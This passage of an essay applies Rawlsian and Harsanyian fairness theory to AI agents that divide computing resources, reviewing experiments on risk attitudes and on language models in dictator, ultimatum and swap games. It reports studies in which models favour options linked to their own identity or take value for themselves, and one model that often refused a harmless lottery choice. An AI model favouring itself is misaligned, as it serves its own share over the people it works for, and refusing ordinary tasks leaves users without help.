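Rawls's discussion of the economist Francis Edgeworth supports the same reading. Edgeworth thought self-interested people would accept utility as a standard for public policy, because over many decisions it would probably give each of them the best result. Rawls replies that this works only if each decision has a small and temporary effect and something, such as random movement between positions, ensures that gains and losses even out. He calls these assumptions "extremely unrealistic" for a society, where one change in trade policy can permanently alter the relative position of landowners and industrial workers. At most, he says, Edgeworth's argument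 gives utility a subordinate place in lesser questions of policy. But a fresh role lottery for each allocation does move the parties between positions at random, so Rawls's conditions for averaging hold if the stakes are also small and no loss carries over to the next round.

Some of an agent's decisions have more lasting effects. It might write a standing rule that gives one role priority in every later allocation, or decide which of two jobs keeps the only copy of its saved progress. Later draws cannot make up for these losses, so Rawls's worries about intolerable results and promises that can't be kept apply, although his argument from unknown odds still doesn't. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two men disagreed about moral ideals and that decision theory alone cannot settle who was right. On his account, Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and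 impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality. If an operator wants maximin for a decision with lasting effects and will tell the agent the odds, the operator needs a moral reason to put the worst role first.

### An experiment with unknown odds

People might divide more cautiously if they did not know the odds. In *The Prince and the Pauper*, Leong (2014) tried to create such a thick veil of ignorance with a questionnaire, which 195 people answered with no money at stake. They imagined being one of two identical twins separated at birth, one raised rich and the other poor, who by accident now had a chance to swap places.

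When respondents did not know which twin they were and had no odds, 60% called the swap fair. When they were certain to be the rich twin, 16% did, and when they were certain to be the poor twin, 72% did. The 60% figure is closer to the poor twin's answer, which fits the idea that people under a thick veil imagine the worse position. But judging whether a swap is fair is a different task from choosing a division.

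Leong also had the respondents divide the rich twin's $1 million, but this time they knew the odds:

| Division (rich twin, poor twin) | 20% chance of being rich | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 each | 65% | 34% | 24% |
| $1 million, $0 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| $800,000, $200,000 | 24% | 22% | 55% |
| $200,000, $800,000 | 8% | 40% | 15% |

Leong describes the 20% condition as a very thick veil, but respondents knew their exact odds in that condition, as they did in the other two. The study therefore gives no evidence about how people divide money when they don't know the odds.

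The 50% column is the closest to a role lottery. Maximin favours the equal split there, but only 34% chose it. All four divisions have an expected value of $500,000, and giving $800,000 to the rich twin is the same gamble as giving it to the poor one. Yet 40% favoured the poor twin and 22% the rich one, so something besides the respondents' own prospects influenced their answers, perhaps a wish to compensate the twin who had grown up poor.

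### Letting the other party choose first

An operator can get the maximin division without concealing any odds by using a familiar rule for cutting a cake. One person cuts, everyone else picks a piece, and the cutter takes what is left. In Rawls's version, the cutter makes the pieces equal because that secures the largest piece he can get. Rawls uses the cake to illustrate what he calls perfect procedural justice, where people already agree on what a fair result is and have a procedure sure to produce it. He considers this rare in practice.

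In the 12-unit game, the agent sets t, the other party picks a role, and the agent takes the remaining one. If the other party picks the larger share, the agent gets the smaller of 12 − t and t/2.

| t | Division | Agent's share if the other party chooses first | Agent's expected share under a role lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | (8, 2) | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | (2, 5) | 2 | 3.5 |
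| 12 | (0, 6) | 0 | 3 |

A selfish agent sets t = 8 and commits to (4, 4). It isn't gambling, so its attitude to risk doesn't matter, and it only has to prefer more units to fewer. A risk-neutral selfish agent facing a lottery would commit to (12, 0).

The operator doesn't have to calculate the guaranteed minimum of 4, because the self-interested agent finds it. No one has to measure how much each party would gain, since the other party only has to say which role it prefers. Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation partly for a similar reason, that it needs few detailed comparisons between people's utilities.

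The procedure depends on the other party wanting the better role. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* found that Fable usually chose to help the group even though this lowered its own score. An agent that expects its partner to be this generous might set t = 0, hoping the partner will take role 2 and leave the agent all 12 units.

Harsanyi's objection about waste applies again when the agent chooses first, since (4, 4) wastes a third of the units. Suppose role 2 received only a hundredth of what role 1 gave up. The agent would then set t at about 11.9, leaving each role with about 0.12 units and destroying 98% of the total. Rawls anticipated a similar objection, that maximin would forbid a billion-dollar gain to others if the worst off lost a penny. He answered that such choices do not arise in a just society, where gains to the better off tend to improve the position of the worst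 off too. Nothing similar rules out a very wasteful transfer in the agent's case.

In the case of the two 60-hour jobs, a 70/30 rule lets the other party take the 70 hours and finish, while the agent's job fails. Under a 50/50 rule, both jobs fail. The agent gets nothing either way, so the procedure gives it no reason to prefer the rule that finishes one job. Rawls has a version of his principle that breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst-off positions, under which 70/30 is better. A selfish agent that chooses last would have no reason to apply it. A role lottery would serve the operator better here, because the agent would want the half chance of finishing that 70/30 provides.

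### When the divider knows what the chooser wants

A party that picks first acts like Rawls's enemy, leaving the divider the worst share, only if it wants the same things as the divider. If their tastes differ, the divider can benefit from knowing what the chooser prefers. The economist Vincent Crawford analysed this divide-and-choose problem in 1977.

Suppose agent A must divide 10 units of memory and 10 search credits into two roles, and agent B will choose between them. A values each unit of memory at 3 and each credit at 1, and B values them the other way round. If A knows nothing about B, it can guarantee itself a value of 20 by putting 5 of each in both roles.

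If A knows B's tastes, it can put all the memory and 3 credits in role 1, and the other 7 credits in role 2. Role 1 is worth 10 + 9 = 19 to B and role 2 is worth 21, so B picks role 2. A gets role 1, which is worth 30 + 3 = 33 to it. B chose freely and got slightly more than the 20 it would have had from identical roles, but A took nearly all the benefit of their different tastes. Giving A all the memory and B all the credits would have been worth 30 to each.

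So the knowledge of the jobs that makes an agent a useful divider also helps it design a role that the other party will only just accept. In a role lottery, that knowledge would not help a risk-neutral A, because knowing B's tastes cannot change which role A draws. The two roles together are always worth 40 to A, so it expects 20 from an even draw however it divides the goods.

Business partners use a form of divide-and-choose when they separate. Under a buy-sell clause, one partner names a price for a half share of the business, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. If the whole business is worth 100 to the partner who names the price, she can guarantee herself 50 by naming a price of 50. She either sells her half for 50, or buys the other half for 50 and owns a business worth 100 to her.

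She can do better if she knows what the business is worth to the other partner. If it is worth 60 to him, he will sell his half for anything above 30, so she names 31, buys it and comes out 69 ahead. If it is worth 140 to him, he will buy her half at anything below 70, so she names 69 and sells.

If he has no cash and cannot borrow, she can press him even harder, perhaps by naming 20. Buying at that price would leave him 40 ahead, but he can't pay, so he has to sell. A party choosing between roles in an AI system can also lack a real choice. If role 1 requires a tool that only the dividing agent can use, the other party has to take role 2, whatever it contains. Before relying on this procedure, the operator has to check that the party choosing first could carry out every role.

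## Does the choice reveal fairness or only an attitude to risk?

Suppose an agent facing a role lottery in the 12-unit game commits to (8, 2). The agent could be acting out of fairness, since it gives up 4 units in role 1, or it could be selfish and dislike gambling, since the 2 units in role 2 insure it against an unlucky draw. The operator needs to know which, because an agent that shares only out of caution will stop sharing once it learns that it holds the better role, or once a new prompt makes it more willing to take risks.

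### What each attitude to risk produces

Economists often summarise a person's risk attitude in one number, g, her constant relative risk aversion. "Constant" means that she is just as cautious about a gamble if someone doubles every payoff in it. Her utility from x units is

u(x) = x^(1 − g) / (1 − g)

or the logarithm of x when g = 1. A risk-neutral person has g = 0, a cautious person has a positive g, and a person who enjoys risk has a negative one.

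Before the draw, a selfish agent chooses t to maximise ½u(12 − t) + ½u(t/2). A small increase in t costs it that amount in role 1 and brings it half as much in role 2. At the best t, the two effects on its expected utility cancel out:

(12 − t)^(−g) = ½ × (t/2)^(−g)

With x₁ = 12 − t and x₂ = t/2, this rearranges to

x₂ / x₁ = (1/2)^(1/g)

The table gives the result for several values of g. To show how much caution each value implies, the last column gives the sure amount that the agent would accept in place of an even chance of 12 or 4 units, a gamble worth 8 on average.

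| g | x₂ / x₁ | Division | Expected share | Sure amount worth as much as an even chance of 12 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (12, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | (8, 2) | 5 | 7.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | (6, 3) | 4.5 | 6.93 |
| 2 | 0.71 | (4.97, 3.51) | 4.24 | 6 |
| As g grows without limit | 1 | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The ½ in the formula is the fraction of each unit that survives the transfer. If the fraction were k, the ratio would be k^(1/g). With no loss, k is 1 and the ratio is 1 for every positive g, so a slightly cautious agent and an extremely cautious one both commit to (6, 6). A risk-neutral agent is then indifferent among all splits, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the most unequal one, (12, 0) or (0, 12). The loss makes insurance expensive, and how much of it a selfish agent buys shows how cautious it is. (The game cannot distinguish a risk-neutral agent from a risk-seeking one, since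 both choose (12, 0).)

A dislike of inequality can produce the same divisions without any caution. Take a risk-neutral agent that subtracts α units from its payoff for every unit of difference between the roles, whichever role it holds. For t up to 8, the difference is 12 − 3t/2, so before the draw the agent values a rule at

6 − t/4 − α × (12 − 3t/2)

Each extra unit of t lowers the agent's average payoff by a quarter of a unit and narrows the gap by one and a half units. If α is more than 1/6, the agent raises t until the allocation is (4, 4). An operator who assumed that the agent was selfish would conclude from this choice that it was infinitely averse to risk, when it is actually indifferent to risk and mildly dislikes inequality.

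### An experiment with an empty role

The 12-unit game comes from a laboratory experiment that economist Hannah Hörisch designed to separate these two motives. Hörisch (2008), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, reports three versions of the game, which 167 students played at the University of Mannheim for one euro per unit:

| Version | Who gets the other share | Participants | Mean transfer | Men | Women |
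|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Another participant | 36 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Role lottery | Another participant | 131 | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Role lottery with an empty role | Nobody | 167 | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |

In the third version, the participant chose t, and a random draw then gave her either 12 − t or t/2. Nobody received the other amount. She faced the same gamble as in the second version, but with no other person to be fair to. A person who cares only about her own prospects should therefore choose the same t in both versions, and if she chooses differently, the second person must matter to her.

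Everyone played two of the three versions, always including the one with the empty role. Half the room played one version while the other half played another and served as the second persons, so every choice took effect. Participants did not learn any results until the end.

Under the role lottery, participants gave up 3.48 units, more than twice as much as dictators who knew their role. Much of this looks like insurance, because they gave up 3.07 units even when nobody held the other role. Across the whole sample, the difference between these two amounts could easily be chance (p = 0.20), but a more sensitive test, which compared choices within the 131 people who played both versions, did find a difference (p = 0.037).

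The difference came from the women, who gave up 1.3 units more when another person held the other role. The men's average hardly changed. If we assume that insurance was the women's only motive, their average transfers give a g of about 0.46 when the other role was empty and 0.67 when a person held it. Someone who made that assumption and saw only the role lottery would have overestimated the women's caution by nearly half.

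Although the men's average stayed steady, 24% of them gave up more with a second person present and 23% gave up less, while 53% did not change. Giving up less can also be a social choice. When a real person holds the other role, somebody could have had the units lost in the transfer, so a participant who wants the largest total has a new reason to give up less. But some people would probably change their answer if they played the same version twice, and the experiment did not measure how many.

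Only 14% of participants chose (4, 4) under the role lottery, so maximin had little support. Hardly any of those who chose it were extremely cautious. Three people chose it whether or not someone else held the other role, while 14 chose it only when someone did, so their choice of an equal division did not require infinite risk aversion.

The working paper's abstract says that men prefer more equal divisions mostly for insurance, while women also value equality. The same economist published the article under her later name as *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2010). The article's abstract says that "many subjects" have both motives and does not mention gender. The later wording is safer because only 40 women played the role lottery, and in the working paper's regression the difference between how women and men responded to a second person narrowly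 misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

### Imagining the reverse, and choices that may not count

A person who gives up more when someone else is present may care about that person's payoff, or she may be following a rule she would want others to follow. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us* (Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2024), participants decided whether to "sell a lemon", which benefits the seller and hurts the buyer. Some decided before they knew their role, and others after learning they were the seller.

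The experiment tests whether uncertainty about roles brings out what the two economists call Kantian concerns. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, an earlier version of the paper, explains that a person with such concerns judges an action by what she would get if the roles were reversed and the other person did the same to her.

Making the uncertainty about roles prominent led to kinder choices. Participants were more selfish when the instructions described the decision as a market transaction. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate that the market wording weakened participants' concern for the other person but left their Kantian concern about as strong.

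The distinction matters in the 12-unit game because Kantian reasoning doesn't always favour sharing. Suppose a risk-neutral person in role 1 asks what she would get on average if she were equally likely to be in either role and whoever held role 1 behaved as she does. Her average would be 6 − t/4, which is highest when t is zero, so she gives up nothing. This is the same average Harsanyi uses, but she reaches it without a lottery. By contrast, someone who is uncomfortable being far ahead of the other person may give up several units, even though half of them are lost.

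Experiments in which participants don't know whether their choice will count suggest a motive other than insurance. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that dictators become less selfish under role uncertainty. Insurance can't explain this, because a participant's choice affected her own payoff only if she became the dictator. In *Standard vs random dictator games*, Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano (2021) had 88 students in Seville divide €10 eleven times, with the chance that the choice would take effect falling from 100% to zero. A selfish participant should give nothing at any odds above zero, but on average participants gave more as their choice became less likely to count, presumably because a generous choice has a low expected cost when it is unlikely to take effect.

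Wording also affected how much students gave. Mesa-Vázquez and colleagues told half the students the chance that their choice would be implemented, and the other half the chance that it would not. The first group gave €3.69 on average and the second €4.89, although the two descriptions contain the same information.

An operator should therefore make sure the agent knows its rule will take effect. If the operator collected a rule from each of several agents and picked one at random, some agents might write generous rules because they did not expect their own to be used. *The Distributional Impact of Risk Heterogeneity, Risk Responsibility and Control* (Tausch, 2014) describes a similar effect in its review of voting experiments. In work by Shayo and Harel, people were less likely to vote for an equitable allocation if their vote was more likely to be decisive.

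Fixing the chooser's pay also removes her risk. Tausch reports that when Dickinson and Tiefenthaler asked people with fixed pay to divide resources between two others, about 54% equalised the results and about 11% chose the largest total. These choosers faced no risk, so many people evidently like equality for its own sake. But as Hörisch points out, someone with fixed pay can also impose a very unequal division on others without any risk to herself. Under a role lottery, the chooser may end up with the low share.

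### People choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In the largest of these experiments, people chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping their group. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 participants for five studies and analysed the choices of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, where some fields were much richer than others. The assistant could help those in the poorest fields, or it could maximise the number of trees harvested by helping those in the richest. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

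| Study | Participants recruited | What was distinctive | Effect of the veil on choosing to help the worst off (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Participants harvested in a real-time game | 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

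An odds ratio of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. (The other group members were bots in every study, but only the participants in study 4 knew it.)

To see whether caution explained the effect, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about risk. In study 1, their answers accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Participants also explained their choices in their own words, and whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51.2%. The researchers conclude that fairness drives these choices more than attitudes to risk do.

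That comparison favours fairness more than it should. The questionnaire measured a general attitude, which may be a poor guide to how someone feels about one game with a small bonus. The explanations were about the choice they were supposed to predict, and participants gave them after making it. Someone who helped the poorest fields to protect herself might still call her choice fair. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field would be hers, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone", which could express either motive.

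The variations in the design are better evidence on this question than the percentages. In study 4, as in Hörisch's empty role, participants knew that no other person would benefit. The veil still moved them towards helping the worst off, as one would expect if they were insuring themselves. Study 5 removed the verbal descriptions but kept the charts of possible harvests, so participants could still see the gamble, and the veil's effect on their choices was not significant. Caution alone should have produced the same effect with or without the words. The veil still made these participants mention fairness more often, so talking about fairness doesn't reliably lead to choosing it.

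The best evidence against a pure insurance motive comes from the choices participants made after learning their position. After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In study 2, some of those who had chosen to help the worst off now had a rich field and would have lost by repeating their choice. Of those who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% repeated it, compared with 30% of those who had always known their field. They all knew their position by then, so they had no reason to insure themselves against a bad one. When participants knew that the others were bots, the veil no longer had a significant effect of this kind, which also suggests that it mattered whether the others were real people. However, because the round was hypothetical, participants gave up nothing by repeating their choice.

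### Buchak's case for letting caution decide

The experiments treat caution and fairness as rival explanations. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead derives a principle of fairness from caution, in an argument that Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, sets out and criticises. She starts from the idea that two people can value every result equally and still differ in how much weight they give to the chance of doing better than the worst result. With two equally likely roles, such a person values a rule at

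u(worse share) + r(½) × [u(better share) − u(worse share)]

where r turns a probability into a weight. If r(½) is ½, this is ordinary expected utility. In one of Buchak's examples, r(p) = p², so an even chance of the better share gets a weight of only ¼. The worse role then counts three times as much as the better one.

In the 12-unit game with u(x) = x, this weighting gives (12, 0) a value of 3, (8, 2) a value of 3.5 and (4, 4) a value of 4. The agent commits to (4, 4), as would any agent for which r(½) is below one third. An equal division required unlimited risk aversion in the earlier table, but here a selfish agent with a fairly ordinary dislike of gambling chooses it, so it is even weaker evidence about the agent's motive.

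Buchak's argument has five premises. People in the original position agree on how good each outcome would be for the person who gets it, and each thinks they are equally likely to be anyone. They choose by the weighted rule above, and we should credit them with the most cautious attitude to risk that is still reasonable. Their preferences determine the right principle for society. She concludes that we should give more weight to the interests of the worse off but not ignore the better off, which is a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's.

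Weithman challenges the premise about equal chances. To calculate their prospects, the parties would have to know how many people each principle would place in each social class, and he doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles. Buchak answered a similar objection in 2023 by supposing that the information was available and arguing that having it would not make the parties less impartial. Weithman replies that impartiality is not enough, because principles for the basic structure of society should express more demanding moral ideals, and those ideals rule out giving the parties this information. He accepts that Buchak's approach may suit other questions of distribution.

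A role lottery over an agent's allocation seems to be such a question, since the roles and their odds are known. The premise about caution is harder to satisfy. Buchak defends it with the principle that, when our decisions expose someone else to risk and we don't know her attitude to risk, we should assume she is as cautious as is reasonable. An agent that writes an allocation rule also gambles with the other party's share. If it is risk-neutral and commits to (12, 0), it gives the other party an even chance of nothing, which that party might have given up a good deal to avoid. The lottery makes the agent consider both roles, but it judges them by its own tolerance for risk. An operator who accepts Buchak's principle therefore has to allow for the other party's caution in some other way, such as by guaranteeing a minimum share.

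### How cautious language models are

Testing an agent with ordinary gambles may not let an operator predict its allocation rule. Kariv and Zame argued in 2008 that, under certain assumptions, people's choices in front of the veil determine their choices behind it. *Is the Veil of Ignorance Transparent?* argues that the inference often works only from ethical choices to attitudes to everyday risk. Hörisch's game shows why predictions from gambles can fail, since the women's choices with an empty role would not have predicted what they did when another person held it. By measuring g, then, the operator learns at most what the agent would do if it were selfish.

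Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered language models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and compared it with sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it values as much as the gamble. Among OpenAI's full-size models, this rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The paper treats 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. (The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, but the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, so a model that switches between 9 and 10 scores about 9.5.)

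Under the formula for constant relative risk aversion, a certainty equivalent of 7.57 means that g is about 0.29. A selfish agent with that attitude to risk, starting with 12 units, commits to roughly (10.2, 0.9), while a risk-neutral one commits to (12, 0). A model would choose (8, 2) from caution alone only if it valued the gamble at as little as 5 tokens. If newer models care about their own share and have the same attitude to risk in a role lottery, they will write very unequal rules whenever sharing is wasteful.

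Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are closer to risk-neutral because they calculate expected values and ignore much of the context. Two Anthropic models were exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. The researchers did not try to separate a model's risk aversion from how useful extra units are to it. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

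Other studies have found different levels of caution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, and found them all risk-averse. The task may explain the difference. Their models had to answer with a single output token, so they could not write out a calculation, and a standard deviation is harder to turn into an expected value than an even chance of 20 tokens. Consistent with this, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that Qwen3, when allowed to think first, valued gains almost in proportion to their size and switched sharply at the point where the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value. An agent might therefore write a more equal rule when it has to answer at once than when it can reason at length.

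### How far a prompt can move the division

Even a model with a measurable attitude to risk may not keep it when the wording changes. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded the token gamble in dozens of ways that should not matter. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely moved. The estimate for Opus 5 differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw all the choices together or one at a time, and by 0.95 depending on whether the gamble or the sure amount came first. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they show the opposite.)

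A shift of that size would visibly change an allocation. Suppose a selfish agent has a certainty equivalent of 7 tokens under one presentation and 5.54 under another. In the 12-unit game, it would commit to about (9.5, 1.2) in the first case and (8.3, 1.8) in the second, so the change in layout would raise the amount Role 2 receives by half.

Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to a different place in the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model preferred the original option. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the instability appeared only when a model was nearly indifferent. But a role lottery can easily make an agent nearly indifferent. If transfers lose nothing, a risk-neutral agent has no reason to prefer (6, 6) to (12, 0) or the reverse, so its choice could depend on which one the prompt mentions first.

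Instructions about risk can have larger effects. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) used a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more appetite for risk. Base models scored in the mid to high 20s with a direct prompt, in the low 20s with a "cautious" prompt, and between 30 and 45 with an "aggressive" one. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models setting reserve prices for auctions raised them when told to seek risk, but an instruction to avoid risk made almost no difference, apparently because the models were already cautious. *Sparks of Rationality* steered Qwen3 towards fear, instead of giving it instructions about risk, and found that it became more risk-averse.

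The language of the prompt may also affect a model's attitude to risk. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) used the constant-relative-risk-aversion formula to analyse lottery choices that two ChatGPT models made while simulating survey respondents. The models showed different risk attitudes in English and Chinese, and their answers to the Chinese prompts were further from those of the real respondents. Since the models were imitating other people, this is weak evidence of how cautious they would be when choosing for themselves.

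*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep their relative attitude to risk across very different tasks. This consistency would help an operator choose the more cautious of two models, but it would not determine the division, because a model can remain more cautious than others while its own g varies.

An operator could also set the agent's attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely. If this training carried over to allocation, an operator who wanted a selfish agent to commit to (6, 3) could train it towards g = 1. But the operator would then be choosing the division, as with a guaranteed minimum share, and the agent would probably be more cautious in its other work too.

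An operator can test how much of an agent's sharing is insurance by using Hörisch's method of leaving one role empty. The agent writes a rule for the same lottery twice, once with another party in the second role and once with nobody there. If it gives up 4 units both times, caution is enough to explain the rule. If it gives up 4 units only when another party is present, it is responding to that party or to a prompt that mentions one. The operator therefore also has to reword each version several times, and should trust only a difference larger than rewording alone produces.

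## How language models divide when their role is known and when it is not

Random role assignment is useful only if the agent would favour itself when it knows its role. When researchers asked language models to divide a sum and told them which share was theirs, some models kept everything, some split it evenly and some gave most of it away.

### Dictators, advisers and traders

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play a version of the dictator game. Player A offers player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they divide the pot as proposed, and if B refuses, A keeps all of it. A refusal can't hurt A, so a selfish A offers nothing.

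Some prompts addressed the model as a player, some described the game from outside and asked the model to be player A, and others asked it to advise player A. In a separate "pie game", B could choose either of the two shares A had made. The table shows the average share of the pot that five of the models offered, calculated from the paper's regression estimates for prompts that did not ask for reasons.

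| Model | Advising A | Addressed as a player | Acting as A | Addressed as a player in the pie game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | Not reported |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Most of the ten models offered close to half in at least one version. Cook and colleagues estimate that all the models except Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick avoid unequal outcomes more strongly than people do in similar experiments.

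Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half the pot when it was a player but advised player A to keep almost all of it. An agent that divides computing time for a client may therefore take more for the client than the same model would for itself.

Gemma 3 behaved as a selfish agent should. It offered nothing as a dictator, but split the pot evenly when B could pick the larger share. This is the clearest case in these studies of a procedure changing a model's division. However, the pie game is a version of cutting a cake and letting the other person choose, so it does not show what Gemma 3 would do before a random draw. (Phi 4's even split in the pie game says little about its motives, because an even split is both the fair answer and the selfish one.)

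Cook and colleagues also rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer a buyer a discount of any size. If the buyer declines, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as before, but offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

Rewording the game as a currency trade also changed what counts as a competent answer, because a trader who volunteers a pointless discount is bad at his job. The result therefore does not prove that the earlier even splits were insincere. The new wording may also have kept the models from recognising a famous experiment. Phi 4 had defended an offer of 40% by citing research "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", although acceptance could not raise its payoff in this game. A request to schedule jobs on a shared machine probably looks more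 like the currency trade than the textbook game, so an operator should not count on even splits there.

### Giving away more than half

Some models are much more generous than people in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and others are much less generous. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to divide sums from $10 to $10,000. People in this game offer slightly more than 40% on average. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5%, Gemma 3 23%, and Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, 68%.

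A selfish player might offer 40% to avoid a refusal, but has little reason to offer 68%. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback made some models too polite.

The larger Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of the pot when it played for itself, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person. Three of the other five models also recommended lower offers when advising someone. This agrees with what Cook and colleagues found for Llama 4 Scout and the Mistral Small models. It is a reason to test an agent in the capacity it will work in.

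Cook and colleagues found that the size of the pot made no meaningful difference, but in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, each tenfold increase lowered Llama 3.2's offers by 13 percentage points and raised Gemma 3's by about 6. The models received no money in either study, so a larger pot only changed the number in the prompt.

### Why the same model can look fair and selfish

Han and colleagues measured self-interest through treasure swaps rather than by asking models to divide something. Each model already held a bundle and could exchange it for another party's. Models almost never accepted a loss to help someone else. They took more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both parties, while people took fewer than half. Phi 4 and two Gemini models also made swaps that benefited only themselves more often than people did.

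Phi 4 splits a pot evenly as a dictator but is more selfish than people when it trades treasure. The model faced a different question in each game. A dictator has to name a number, and half is the obvious choice. In the treasure game, someone else had already made the division, and the question prompted the model to look for a better one.

The reasoning of three models supports this explanation. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal share of the total value or with the other bundles. When the researchers asked about a swap, the models mostly considered their own payoff. In allocations where someone envied another's bundle, that payoff was the main consideration in 65% to 97% of cases.

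Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o a problem in which only one division left everyone equally well off. GPT-4o produced that division once in 100 attempts when it had to work out an answer itself, but picked it more than 80% of the time when it could choose from a short list. An agent that has to write its own allocation rule may therefore be less egalitarian than one that selects a rule from a list.

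Hosseini and Khanna also compared two versions of the same problem, with the decision-maker as an outsider in one and a recipient in the other. People's answers did not change significantly, but the answers of all four models changed, sometimes to the model's advantage and sometimes to its disadvantage.

Random role assignment could in principle correct excessive generosity as well as selfishness, because an agent cannot choose to sacrifice its own share if it does not know which share it will receive. Llama 3.3 could still allocate 92% to role 2, but it would have an even chance of being assigned that role.

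These results come mostly from open models released in 2024 and 2025. Han and colleagues included the newer GPT-5.6-Terra, which also almost never gave up value for someone else.

### Telling a model to be neutral

Instructing a model to be neutral is simpler than holding a lottery, but it had little effect in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025). The researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a job applicant who praised one AI model and dismissed another, a security product built on one of the models, and a medical chatbot built on one of them. The ratings favoured the option associated with the model's own identity 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When they repeated some of the experiments with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%.

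In a word-association task, GPT-4o did not favour the name GPT over its rivals when it ran without a system prompt. It strongly favoured GPT when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and it favoured a competing model when the prompt identified it as that model.

These experiments measured ratings and word associations, and the differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The experiments do not show that a model would take more computing time for itself.

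They do suggest that a role lottery could also work because neither role carries the agent's name when it writes the rule. The usual argument assumes an agent that pursues a payoff. A model that merely associates its own name with good things may have no such aim, but it could still favour the share with its name on it. Removing the name might remove this bias even if the agent is indifferent to what it receives. If the bias disappeared, an operator could not tell from that alone whether the agent was responding to its payoff or to the missing name.

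### Choosing a principle before the draw

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer studied people who had to choose before they knew their role, and described the work in the 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026).

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's participants were students in 34 groups of five. They considered four principles for distributing income:

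- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is Rawls's maximin rule;
- make the average income as high as possible, which is Harsanyi's rule if money stands in for utility;
- make the average as high as possible while guaranteeing a minimum income;
- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

Each student first practised alone. She chose a principle, a random draw assigned her to one of five income classes, and she received $1 for every $10,000 of income. She also saw what she would have earned under the other principles. Each group then talked for at least five minutes and tried to agree unanimously on one principle, which would set everyone's pay at higher stakes. If a group could not agree, a random draw determined its members' pay.

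This is close to a role lottery, because the participants committed to a principle before a real draw decided what they earned. But they did not set the shares, and they did not know the exact odds of each class during the practice rounds. When they chose as a group, they did not know the income distributions either.

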